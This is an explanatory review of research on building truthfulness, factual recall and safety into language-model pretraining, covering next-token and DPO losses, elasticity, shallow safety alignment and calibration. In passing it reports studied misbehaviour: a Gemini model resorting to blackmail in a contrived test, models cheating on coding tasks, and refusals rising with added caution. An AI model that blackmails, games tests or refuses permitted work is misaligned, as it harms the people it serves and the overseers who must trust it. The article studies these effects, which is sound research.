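# Building truthfulness, factual recall, consistency and safety into language model pretraining

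## How language models are trained and where alignment usually enters

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers first pretrain the model to predict an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. They then post-train it on a far smaller set of example answers, human preferences and scored tasks. Alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers and users intend, has mostly happened during post-training. Some researchers now try to start it during pretraining by changing the text that the model reads or the quantity that training minimises. They want the model to acquire factual knowledge, truthfulness, consistency and safe habits before it learns to hold a conversation.

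### Predicting the next token

Models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, but some are now larger. All but the smallest of the six open models in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) use a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens.

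At each position i in a training text, the model gives a probability to the token x_i that actually comes there. The loss, the number that training drives down, is

L = −Σ log P(x_i | x_<i)

Here x_<i stands for all the tokens before position i, and the sum runs over every position. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the same quantity with the sign reversed, as a sum of log-probabilities to maximise. In Barolo's example, a model that has read "The study found that" might give 8% to "participants" and 3% to "students". If the next token is "participants", that position adds −log 0.08 = 2.53 to the loss; if it is "students", it adds 3.51. Training then adjusts the parameters to give the actual next token slightly more probability next time. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, call this self-supervised learning. The text supplies its own answers,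 so nobody has to label it, and the method can run on trillions of tokens.

The model reaches the lowest loss by matching how often each continuation occurs in the training data. The formula has no term for truth or conduct, so a false sentence counts exactly as much as a true one of the same length.

A model that has had only this kind of training is a base model. It has learned grammar, many facts and a good deal of programming, and it can often do a new task if the prompt gives a few worked examples for it to continue. It follows plain instructions badly because it treats them as more text to continue. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 might start explaining gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if filling in a random webpage.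 InstructGPT, the version that OpenAI had post-trained, answered that people went to the Moon and took pictures.

### The stages and their sizes

Developers of proprietary models keep the detailed make-up of their training data private, so the best evidence on the stages comes from open models.

Pretraining uses nearly all the training data. For a fixed amount of compute, training on roughly 20 tokens per parameter works best, but *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that recent production models use hundreds to thousands, because a small model trained for longer takes less compute to run. DeepSeek trained the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 and 33 trillion tokens.

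Midtraining keeps the same loss but changes the data. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual sources: filtered web pages, code, mathematics, questions with answers, synthetic textbooks and long documents. During this stage, developers usually make each update smaller and lengthen the text that the model can take in at once. The amount of data varies widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 100 to 500 billion tokens as typical, while the K2 Team uses about 1.9 trillion. The mix matters for alignment research because it already contains assistant-like text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, include instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for later stages, and the K2 Team adds transcripts of agents performing tasks. Recent base models therefore often differ noticeably from a model that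 only imitates web text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with the answers it should give. The loss is again a sum of log-probabilities, but only over the answer's tokens. InstructGPT used about 13,000 such demonstrations, written by people. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model was trained on 250 billion tokens during SFT.

Preference training and reinforcement learning use judgements of whole answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. For mathematics or code, a program can check the result and give the reward directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model. Developers sometimes depart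 from the usual order of these steps. For its largest model, the K2 Team ran reinforcement learning first, on five specialist copies, then merged their weights and did supervised fine-tuning last.

The recipe in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) recurs in research on early alignment. The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters to find out whether documents about AI shape how a model behaves. They used 500 billion tokens of web text for pretraining and 50 billion for midtraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) took about 4 billion tokens, from two passes over a set built around 2.15 million conversations, and direct preference optimization (DPO) used 270,000 pairs of answers. About 150,000 of the conversations and 26,000 of the pairs concerned safety. If the safety conversations were of average length, they made up about one in 2,000 of all training tokens.

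The table compares this recipe with three larger ones. The counts for SmolLM3, a small open model, and for Olmo 3 come from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Midtraining tokens | Post-training tokens | Post-training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, 6.9B | 500 billion | 50 billion | about 4 billion (SFT only) | 0.7% |
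| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion | 0.7% |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion | 0.3% |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 21.9 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 250 billion (SFT only) | 1.0% |

The shares are close to what OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reported for InstructGPT, where post-training used under 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Such small shares are part of the appeal of moving alignment earlier, but they do not show that post-training is weak, which is disputed. They also understate the effort post-training takes. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 47 days to reach the end of base training. Post-training took another 9 days, partly because the team ran each stage several times with different settings.

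Tice and colleagues' models were pretrained on about 72 tokens per parameter, compared with around 3,000 for the K2-Horizon 7B model.

### The DPO loss

DPO needs a closer look, because several proposals for earlier alignment borrow its loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the goal of RLHF: find the model π that earns the highest average reward r, minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from a fixed reference model π_ref. The best possible model for that goal has a known form,

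π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y an answer, and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is far too expensive to compute. But the equation can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

A standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depend only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers share the prompt, so Z(x) cancels, and the loss is

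L_DPO = −E [ log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ) ]

E is the average over a dataset of comparisons. In each comparison, y_w is the preferred answer (w for "win") and y_l is the rejected one. π_θ is the model in training, with parameters θ, and π_ref is normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. β sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference model.

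Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.2 and the rejected answer 0.4. (Real answers have many tokens and therefore tiny probabilities, but the loss depends only on the ratios.) At the start of training, π_θ equals π_ref, so both ratios are 1, both logs are 0, σ(0) = 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. After some training, the model gives the preferred answer 0.4 and the rejected answer 0.2. The ratios are now 2 and 0.5, and their logs, 0.693 and −0.693, differ by 1.386. With β = 0.5, the bracket equals 0.693, σ(0.693) = 0.667, and the loss falls to 0.405.

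With β = 0.1, the same swap lowers the loss only to 0.626. To reach 0.405, the model would have to shift the odds between the two answers by a factor of 1,024, compared with 4 when β = 0.5. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to its reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly describes the reference model as implicitly penalizing drift. Values of β are not comparable across all versions of the method. For example, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) uses β = 5 in a variant that adjusts for answer length.

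The size of each update also depends on how wrong the model still is. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair is weighted by one minus the value of σ in the loss. In the example, with β = 0.5, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.333 as the model comes to favour the right answer. When they removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

The loss depends only on how the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected answer's. If the preferred answer had dropped from 0.2 to 0.1 and the rejected one from 0.4 to 0.05, the ratios would be 0.5 and 0.125, their logs would still differ by 1.386, and the loss would be the same 0.405. The lost probability would have gone to other answers that nobody compared. A falling DPO loss therefore doesn't prove that the model has become more likely to give the preferred answer.

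### Four aims that come apart

Researchers want to move four different things into the earlier stages, and papers do not always keep them separate.

Factual recall means producing a fact from the training text when someone asks for it. Truthfulness means not asserting falsehoods, including popular ones that the training text repeats. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the difference with a misconception that half of all people hold. A developer may want a model to have learned about the misconception, but certainly does not want the model to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. A model can store the right fact and still repeat the misconception, while a model that answers "I don't know" to every question asserts nothing false but recalls nothing. A hallucination, which is a plausible but false statement by a model, can come from a failure of either recall or truthfulness.

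Logical consistency means that answers do not contradict one another under negation, implication or rewording. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia, Canberra is not, and the capital is in New South Wales is consistent, but all three answers are false. Another model may correctly recall Canberra when asked for the capital, then contradict itself by answering yes to "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?"

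Safe conduct covers refusing to help with serious harm and, when the model acts as an assistant or agent, avoiding behavior such as deception and the pursuit of power. A truthful answer can still be unsafe, as with accurate instructions for making a poison. OpenAI found InstructGPT more truthful than GPT-3 but warned that a model better at following instructions may also be easier to misuse. Models with similar factual recall can also differ in safe conduct. The post-trained models that Tice and colleagues tested on PopQA, a test of factual recall, all scored 0.10 or 0.11, but they differed widely in how often they chose a misaligned action.

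### Three ways to intervene

The next-token loss has few moving parts, and each kind of early intervention acts on a different one.

A developer can change the training text, and so the tokens x that the model learns to predict, by deleting documents, rewriting them or adding synthetic ones. Tice and colleagues tested deletion and addition, neither of which required changing the training code. For one model, they removed the documents that a blocklist flagged for discussing AI, 9.3% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. For others, they kept the web text unchanged and added synthetic documents amounting to about 1% of the data.

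Labeling keeps the document's text unchanged and adds a marker before or inside it, such as a tag for safe or unsafe text. The marker becomes part of x_<i, so the model learns what text tends to follow each tag. When the model is in use, the developer supplies the desirable tag. OpenAI's 2022 post listed control tokens like these, along with data filtering, among earlier research on reducing harmful output.

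The third way is to change the loss, either by adding a term to −log P or by replacing it. The new term might penalise contradictory answers, or it might reward rollouts (continuations written by the model being trained) that a second model judges to be true. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) changes the loss by applying reinforcement learning to checkpoints from partway through a 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining run of 50 billion tokens. Rollouts add computation to training because the model has to generate text as well as read it.

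### What "pretraining" means in this literature

Few research groups can afford to train a model from scratch. Each of Tice and colleagues' full runs, for example, took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips. Much work on "pretraining" for alignment therefore uses midtraining or continued pretraining, which is more training of the same kind on an existing base model. Sources use these terms differently. Tice and colleagues generally use "pretraining data" for all unstructured text that a model sees before post-training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats continued pretraining as another name for midtraining. *OctoThinker* (2025) offers its own definition of midtraining because none is agreed, and traces the term to a mid-2024 OpenAI job advertisement.

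Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, draw a more useful distinction, in which midtraining mixes specialized documents with general text and continued pretraining is the limiting case with no general text. They compared the two on code and mathematics, in models of 70 and 160 million parameters. After fine-tuning, the midtrained models did better on the target subject and forgot less of what they had learned from the web. Timing may explain part of the gap, because training on the code mixture began after 12.6 billion tokens and training on pure code began after 83 billion.

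The concentration of the added documents also matters when interpreting a result. One variant from Tice and colleagues trains on 500 million tokens of synthetic documents during midtraining, where they make up about 1% of the text. Another trains on the same 500 million tokens within a final billion tokens of continued pretraining, where they make up half. The second approach uses about a five-hundredth as much data as pretraining from scratch, and it can show that a finished base model is still open to change. Only a full pretraining run can show whether the same documents would have as much effect when scattered through trillions of tokens of ordinary text.

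## Is behaviour settled in pretraining or afterwards?

Changing pretraining is worth the expense only if the effects survive post-training. Developers can leave the web text alone and concentrate on the last 1% of the data if post-training overwrites the base model's behaviour, but not if it only hides that behaviour. Good evidence supports both views, partly because researchers have measured different kinds of behaviour.

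### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the most formal argument that behaviour is settled in pretraining. It describes language models as elastic, meaning that a fine-tuned model tends to return towards its pretraining distribution when it is trained a little further. The argument starts from data compression. If a model gives a text probability p, the best code for that text is −log₂ p bits long, so a model that lowers its next-token loss also becomes a better compressor. All the stages of training together then amount to a search for one code that compresses every dataset the model has seen.

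Ji and colleagues picture a dataset as a branching tree, in which each path spells out a text and each branch carries a probability. A model of finite size can learn the tree only down to some depth. When it has to compress several datasets at once, the probability on each branch becomes an average weighted by size:

p = (|D₁| p₁ + |D₂| p₂ + |D₃| p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ a small later dataset, such as one that a customer uses for fine-tuning. |D| is the amount of data. The largest dataset dominates the average. Assuming also that a few texts in each dataset carry most of the probability (a Pareto distribution), Ji and colleagues derive

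dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|

Here γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses the pretraining data and the alignment data, respectively. Both rise as the new dataset grows. Θ means "proportional up to a constant factor", so the fit to the alignment data worsens about k times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. For Olmo 3 7B, k is about 130 if all post-training data counts as alignment data.

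The same relation holds for two springs joined end to end. One force stretches both, and the softer spring stretches further. In the model, the size of the dataset plays the part of stiffness. The stretch is the change in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

F ∝ |D_i| · ΔD_KL(P_θ ‖ P_Di)

P_θ is the model's distribution and P_Di that of dataset i.

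This formula depends on the amount of data, whatever training stage the data belong to, so behaviour learned from a large enough fine-tuning set would be just as hard to change as behaviour learned in pretraining. The formula also ignores the order of training, because its derivation treats the model as fitted to all three datasets at once. A real model is trained on them one after another, and the latest updates can affect it far more than their share of the text would suggest.

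In the first of two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, saving a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones (backward). Training loss was lower going backward in all 27 comparisons. With Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, the loss was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward. The smallest gap was between 0.1719 backward and 0.1721 forward. This is weak evidence for elasticity, the tendency of a model to return towards its pretraining distribution. The later checkpoint has already passed through the earlier state, so going back may be easy whether or not it leads towards that distribution.

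In the second experiment, the team tested for a rebound by training Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer at first, but they lost that safety faster during the unsafe training and ended up less safe. Training on positive and negative film reviews produced the same pattern. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models, and in checkpoints of the small model TinyLlama that were pretrained on more text. The TinyLlama comparison tests the theory most directly because it varies the amount of pretraining text (D₁), although only from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

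### Shallow safety alignment

Another result suggested that safety training leaves most of the base model's behaviour in place. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared how the base and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B predicted each token of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The KL divergence between the two versions' predictions was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

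The base models had already learned how refusals continue. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when its answers were prefilled with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training could therefore succeed by changing little more than the opening words. The usual methods also do little to teach a model more than this. Human-written example answers do not start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuation that would be penalized. The resulting safety was fragile. After six training steps on 100 harmful examples, the failure rate of the safety-trained Llama 2 rose from 1.5% to 87.9%.

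The training method explains shallowness better than a limit on post-training does. Qi and colleagues got a deeper effect by adding training examples that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, summed over the whole answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The model's internal states may also contain information about harm that its output doesn't show. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the internal signal that a text is harmful became clearer as the harmful answer went on, although the researchers could read it well only at the special tokens that normally open an assistant's turn.

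### Biases that follow the base model

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping fine-tuning data between models. OLMo-7B is normally fine-tuned on Tulu-2 and T5-11B on Flan. They fine-tuned each base model on both datasets, using three random seeds for each combination, and scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a resource to allocate, with and without first asking whether it should be more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1.

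Biases were more similar among models with the same base than among models fine-tuned on the same dataset, which suggests that the fine-tuning data was not their main cause. On a measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is perfect and 0 means that the groups overlap, grouping by base model scored 0.104, by dataset 0.028 and at random 0.014. Even a score of 0.104 means that the groups overlap heavily. The same ordering appeared in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned.

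Some of these biases were almost invisible before fine-tuning. On a test of whether prior beliefs sway a model's judgement of logically valid arguments, the OLMo base model scored 0.04 and the T5 base model −0.03. After their usual fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the fine-tuning data were swapped, most models were still biased in the same direction as the normally fine-tuned model with the same base. So fine-tuning made the bias visible, but something in the base model largely determined its direction.

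The cause may not be the pretraining text, since OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size. Itzhak and colleagues trained a limited set of added weights instead of the whole model, which could have understated the effect of fine-tuning, though the community models were not restricted in this way. None of their own runs included preference training or reinforcement learning.

### Post-training and confident errors

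Pretraining appears to make models calibrated, and post-training appears to damage that calibration. A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right. The next-token loss encourages calibration because overstating a probability increases the loss on average. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that models will be calibrated after pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, even over the meanings of whole answers, if the questions resemble the training data. It makes no such prediction for reinforcement learning.

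*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of five open models from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered 22,267 short factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and counted an error as confident at 0.95 or above. At that threshold, a three-token answer has a total probability of about 0.86. The base models made 38 to 104 confident errors each, and the post-trained versions made 560 to 2,061, which is 10 to 35 times as many. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed that 98.6% were real mistakes.

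The average gap between confidence and accuracy also widened, from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama 3.1 8B. The chat format explains only part of this. Three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models when Huang and colleagues gave both the same kind of plain question-and-answer prompt.

To find out which training stage was responsible, the team tested Tülu 3, an openly documented version of Llama 3.1 8B with a published checkpoint after each stage. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The fourth column below is calculated from the counts in the paper.

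| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong | Entropy of first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% (63) | 4.2% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% (258) | 8.0% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% (621) | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% (852) | 13.5% | 1.94 |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability, so the last column shows that this probability becomes more concentrated at each stage. Confident errors rise more than 13-fold because the final model gives confident answers about four times as often as the base model, and those answers are wrong about three times as often. Giving more confident answers is not a fault in itself, because many of the additional ones are right. The loss of reliability is the roughly threefold rise in how often confident answers are wrong,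 which is much smaller than the 13-fold rise in confident errors.

Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. Qwen3-8B's confident errors increase 35-fold in one table and 10-fold in another, and accuracy falls after post-training in one table but rises in another. Confident errors increase from base to finished model in all the tables, so the evidence that they increase is stronger than the evidence for how much.

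The quadrupling during SFT is awkward for the theory that SFT preserves calibration. Perhaps obscure trivia is too unlike the fine-tuning data for the theory to apply. For DPO, Huang and colleagues offer a mechanism. The weight on each pair of answers shrinks as training succeeds but never reaches zero. Training can therefore go on widening the gap between two answers even when the model has no knowledge that would justify it. Their remedy puts a ceiling on the gap by replacing the quantity inside σ with

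min(β Δr, M), where M = 3.8 · exp(−H / ln |V|)

Δr is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, H is the reference model's entropy on the prompt, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The ceiling is 3.8 when the reference model is certain and falls towards 1.4 as its uncertainty grows. A preference pair whose Δr exceeds the ceiling no longer affects training. After eight passes over the preference data, Mistral 7B made 1,559 confident errors with the ceiling and 2,409 without it. After one pass, the figures were 1,591 and 1,630, so the ceiling matters mainly in long training runs.

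Researchers disagree about whether the lost information can be recovered. In 2022, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reported that an RLHF model looked badly miscalibrated, but flattening its probabilities with a single temperature setting largely fixed this. Huang and colleagues found that less could be recovered. They sampled ten answers to each question that a model had confidently got wrong, and for 68.4% of these errors the model kept giving the same false name. Disagreement among repeated answers, a common warning sign of error, distinguished right from wrong answers reasonably well in base models (0.78, where 0.5 is chance) but hardly at all in post-trained ones (0.51).

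### What supervised fine-tuning adds to Gemini

The strongest evidence that SFT matters comes from a much larger system. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which had both SFT and reinforcement learning, with versions that had only SFT on Gemini's own data after pretraining. The two sets of models behaved similarly on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating on a coding task, and on 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

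The comparison removes reinforcement learning but not pretraining, and Google DeepMind credits pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) jointly. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post asked how the models score with pretraining alone. That score would be needed to separate the effect of pretraining from that of SFT. Another commenter suggested that Gemini's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak. Google DeepMind does not extend the finding to other model families.

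Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found something similar in small open models. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion throughout post-training, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers early, and the direction depended on the data. With one dataset of real conversations, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. With the Alpaca dataset, that probability hardly changed, while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Preference training afterwards usually had less effect, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets take similar positions. When the researchers built pairs with clearly opposed values, preference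 training could shift the model too.

Deleting the offending examples from SFT data often fails to remove a bad trait, even when the data causes it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026), Google DeepMind examined three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: expressing distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The team fine-tuned the pretrained model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's data and varied which model had written the answers. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely disappeared with the original answers, which came from two other models. Since the same pretrained model could end up with or without these two traits, pretraining had not settled them.

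The team then changed only part of the data. About 7% of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the date confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The results were the same for blackmail and the 5% of prompts that involved role-play. Replacement answers show the model what to do instead, whereas after deletion it has no such example and seems to follow Gemini's style in the remaining answers.

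Distress followed a different pattern. It fell when the team changed the prompts, but the source of the answers made little difference. When both base models were trained on the same Olmo data, Gemini's showed more distress than Olmo's. Pretraining may therefore contribute to this trait, although other differences between the two models could also explain the result.

### Reinforcement learning for beneficial traits

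OpenAI's results suggest that even the last stage of training can change behaviour broadly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write realistic conversations that test 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, in 12 fields such as health and law. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. They replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training.

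The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that the team had not trained on, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In a narrower experiment, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, and the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On programming tasks with no honest solution, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

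In a control run that kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten evaluations checked improved significantly, so the gains depended on the reward and not just on exposure to the situations. Part of the gain came from greater caution. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversation. Among questions that neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

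The team also tried to undo the training by fine-tuning models to give bad medical advice. The beneficial-trait model's score on HealthBench, a medical test, fell by 0.31, nearly as much as the comparison model's 0.35. But its score on a set of general alignment questions fell by only 0.07, against 0.46 for the comparison model. The comparison model had not been through this round of reinforcement learning, however, so Jagadeesh and colleagues cannot tell whether the beneficial traits made the difference or whether any long run of reinforcement learning would have done the same.

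### Where the two cases conflict

Much of this evidence fits the view that pretraining gives a model a range of possible behaviours and post-training determines which ones it normally shows. For example, base models could continue a refusal but seldom began one, and some biases appeared only after fine-tuning. In *Amuro and Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) had seen the same pattern in ordinary skills. They fine-tuned checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model and found that further pretraining could bring improvements that showed only after fine-tuning. Jagadeesh and colleagues similarly speculate that a model may learn many characters in pretraining, after which a little SFT brings one out and reinforcement learning entrenches it.

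The Gemini and OpenAI results on reinforcement learning are also compatible. Google DeepMind found that its existing reinforcement learning added little to safety. OpenAI found that rewarding general helpfulness had little effect, while rewarding the traits directly had a large one.

The results on biases and on values are harder to reconcile. Itzhak and colleagues found that models' biases resemble those of their base model, while Bhatia and colleagues found that the same base model expresses different opinions when fine-tuned on different SFT data. The two teams measured different things. Example answers can directly demonstrate an opinion on immigration, but few of them demonstrate how to resist anchoring. Plausibly, post-training determines the behaviour its data cover and the base model determines the rest. If so, changes to pretraining should matter most in situations that post-training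 data leave out. This remains a conjecture because Bhatia and colleagues did not test the contribution of pretraining.

The evidence conflicts most sharply on how durable good behaviour is. If rebound is a general law, more alignment training should make a model's good behaviour easier to undo. But when OpenAI compared two models, the good behaviour of the one with more alignment training was harder to undo. Ji and colleagues used at most 10,000 examples of SFT on models of up to 7 billion parameters, then trained them to do the exact opposite. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on a far more capable model and saw the greatest resistance on questions unrelated to the harmful training. Both of its models did much worse on medicine, which the harmful data targeted directly. Rebound may therefore apply to the narrow behaviour that harmful training targets but not to broader character. Settling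 this would require applying the same harmful fine-tuning to models that differ only in how much alignment training they have had and at which stage.

The loss of calibration is a problem for proposals to build truthfulness into pretraining, because a base model can have the desired property and lose most of it within the next 1% of training. A gain measured on a base model is therefore weak evidence about the finished assistant. Tice and colleagues tested their models after post-training and found that the effects of their alignment documents were weaker but still present. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines whether such effects also survive the heavier reasoning training that frontier models receive.

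## Factual recall: storing facts so that the model can retrieve them

A model may get a question wrong because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but cannot retrieve it when asked. More training text or a larger model can fix the first problem, but the second needs a different remedy. The next-token loss doesn't distinguish the two, because it rewards a model for completing sentences like those in its training text, whether or not the model can answer questions about them.

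### Biographies of people who do not exist

Web text is poorly suited to studying the difference because any test question may already appear there with its answer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this by inventing 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. A program wrote six sentences about each person, choosing each from about 50 templates. They pretrained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on these biographies alone, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half, who had appeared in its training data only in their biographies.

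In the basic version, each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order. After 540 passes over the data, the model predicted the first token of each fact with more than 99% accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. More than half of that score came from birth dates, which always came right after the name. A 682-million-parameter model trained for 1,350 passes also failed, whichever fine-tuning settings the researchers tried.

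Changing the biographies solved the problem, with no change to the model or the fine-tuning:

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. In the basic version, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared, when its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had tied the employer to the combination of earlier details, such as the birth date and university, and hardly at all to the person's name, which is all that a question supplies.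 In the model trained on five shuffled wordings, the classifier could read all six facts almost perfectly before the biography had mentioned any of them.

A second remedy was to add questions about half of the people to the pretraining data, alongside everyone's biographies. Accuracy on questions about the other half then reached 86.6%, even when each person had only one biography. However, questions made up 80% of the entries in that mixture, far more than in ordinary pretraining data. Varied biographies of some people also improved recall of others who had only one. That may be why models trained on the web can answer questions at all, since the web has many different descriptions of famous people but may have only one of an obscure person.

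### What large models store but cannot recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in 13 commercial and open models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the fact and asked it either to continue or to answer a question about what came next. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two of them with the fact reversed. They counted a fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either storage test, and as known only if it was right more than half the time on all four recall questions.

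By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since overtaken, had stored 95–98% of the facts. But they failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer immediately, and 11–12% even when they could reason first. Passing one test out of two is easier than passing four out of four, so the scoring explains some of this gap, but not all of it. When Calderon and colleagues counted only the questions that kept the original direction, GPT-5 still missed 17% of the facts it had stored.

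Their comparison of rare and popular facts is more convincing because it scores both the same way. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. It could directly recall 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not directly recall, compared with 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. None of the questions needed several steps of deduction, so reasoning probably helped the models retrieve answers more than deduce them.

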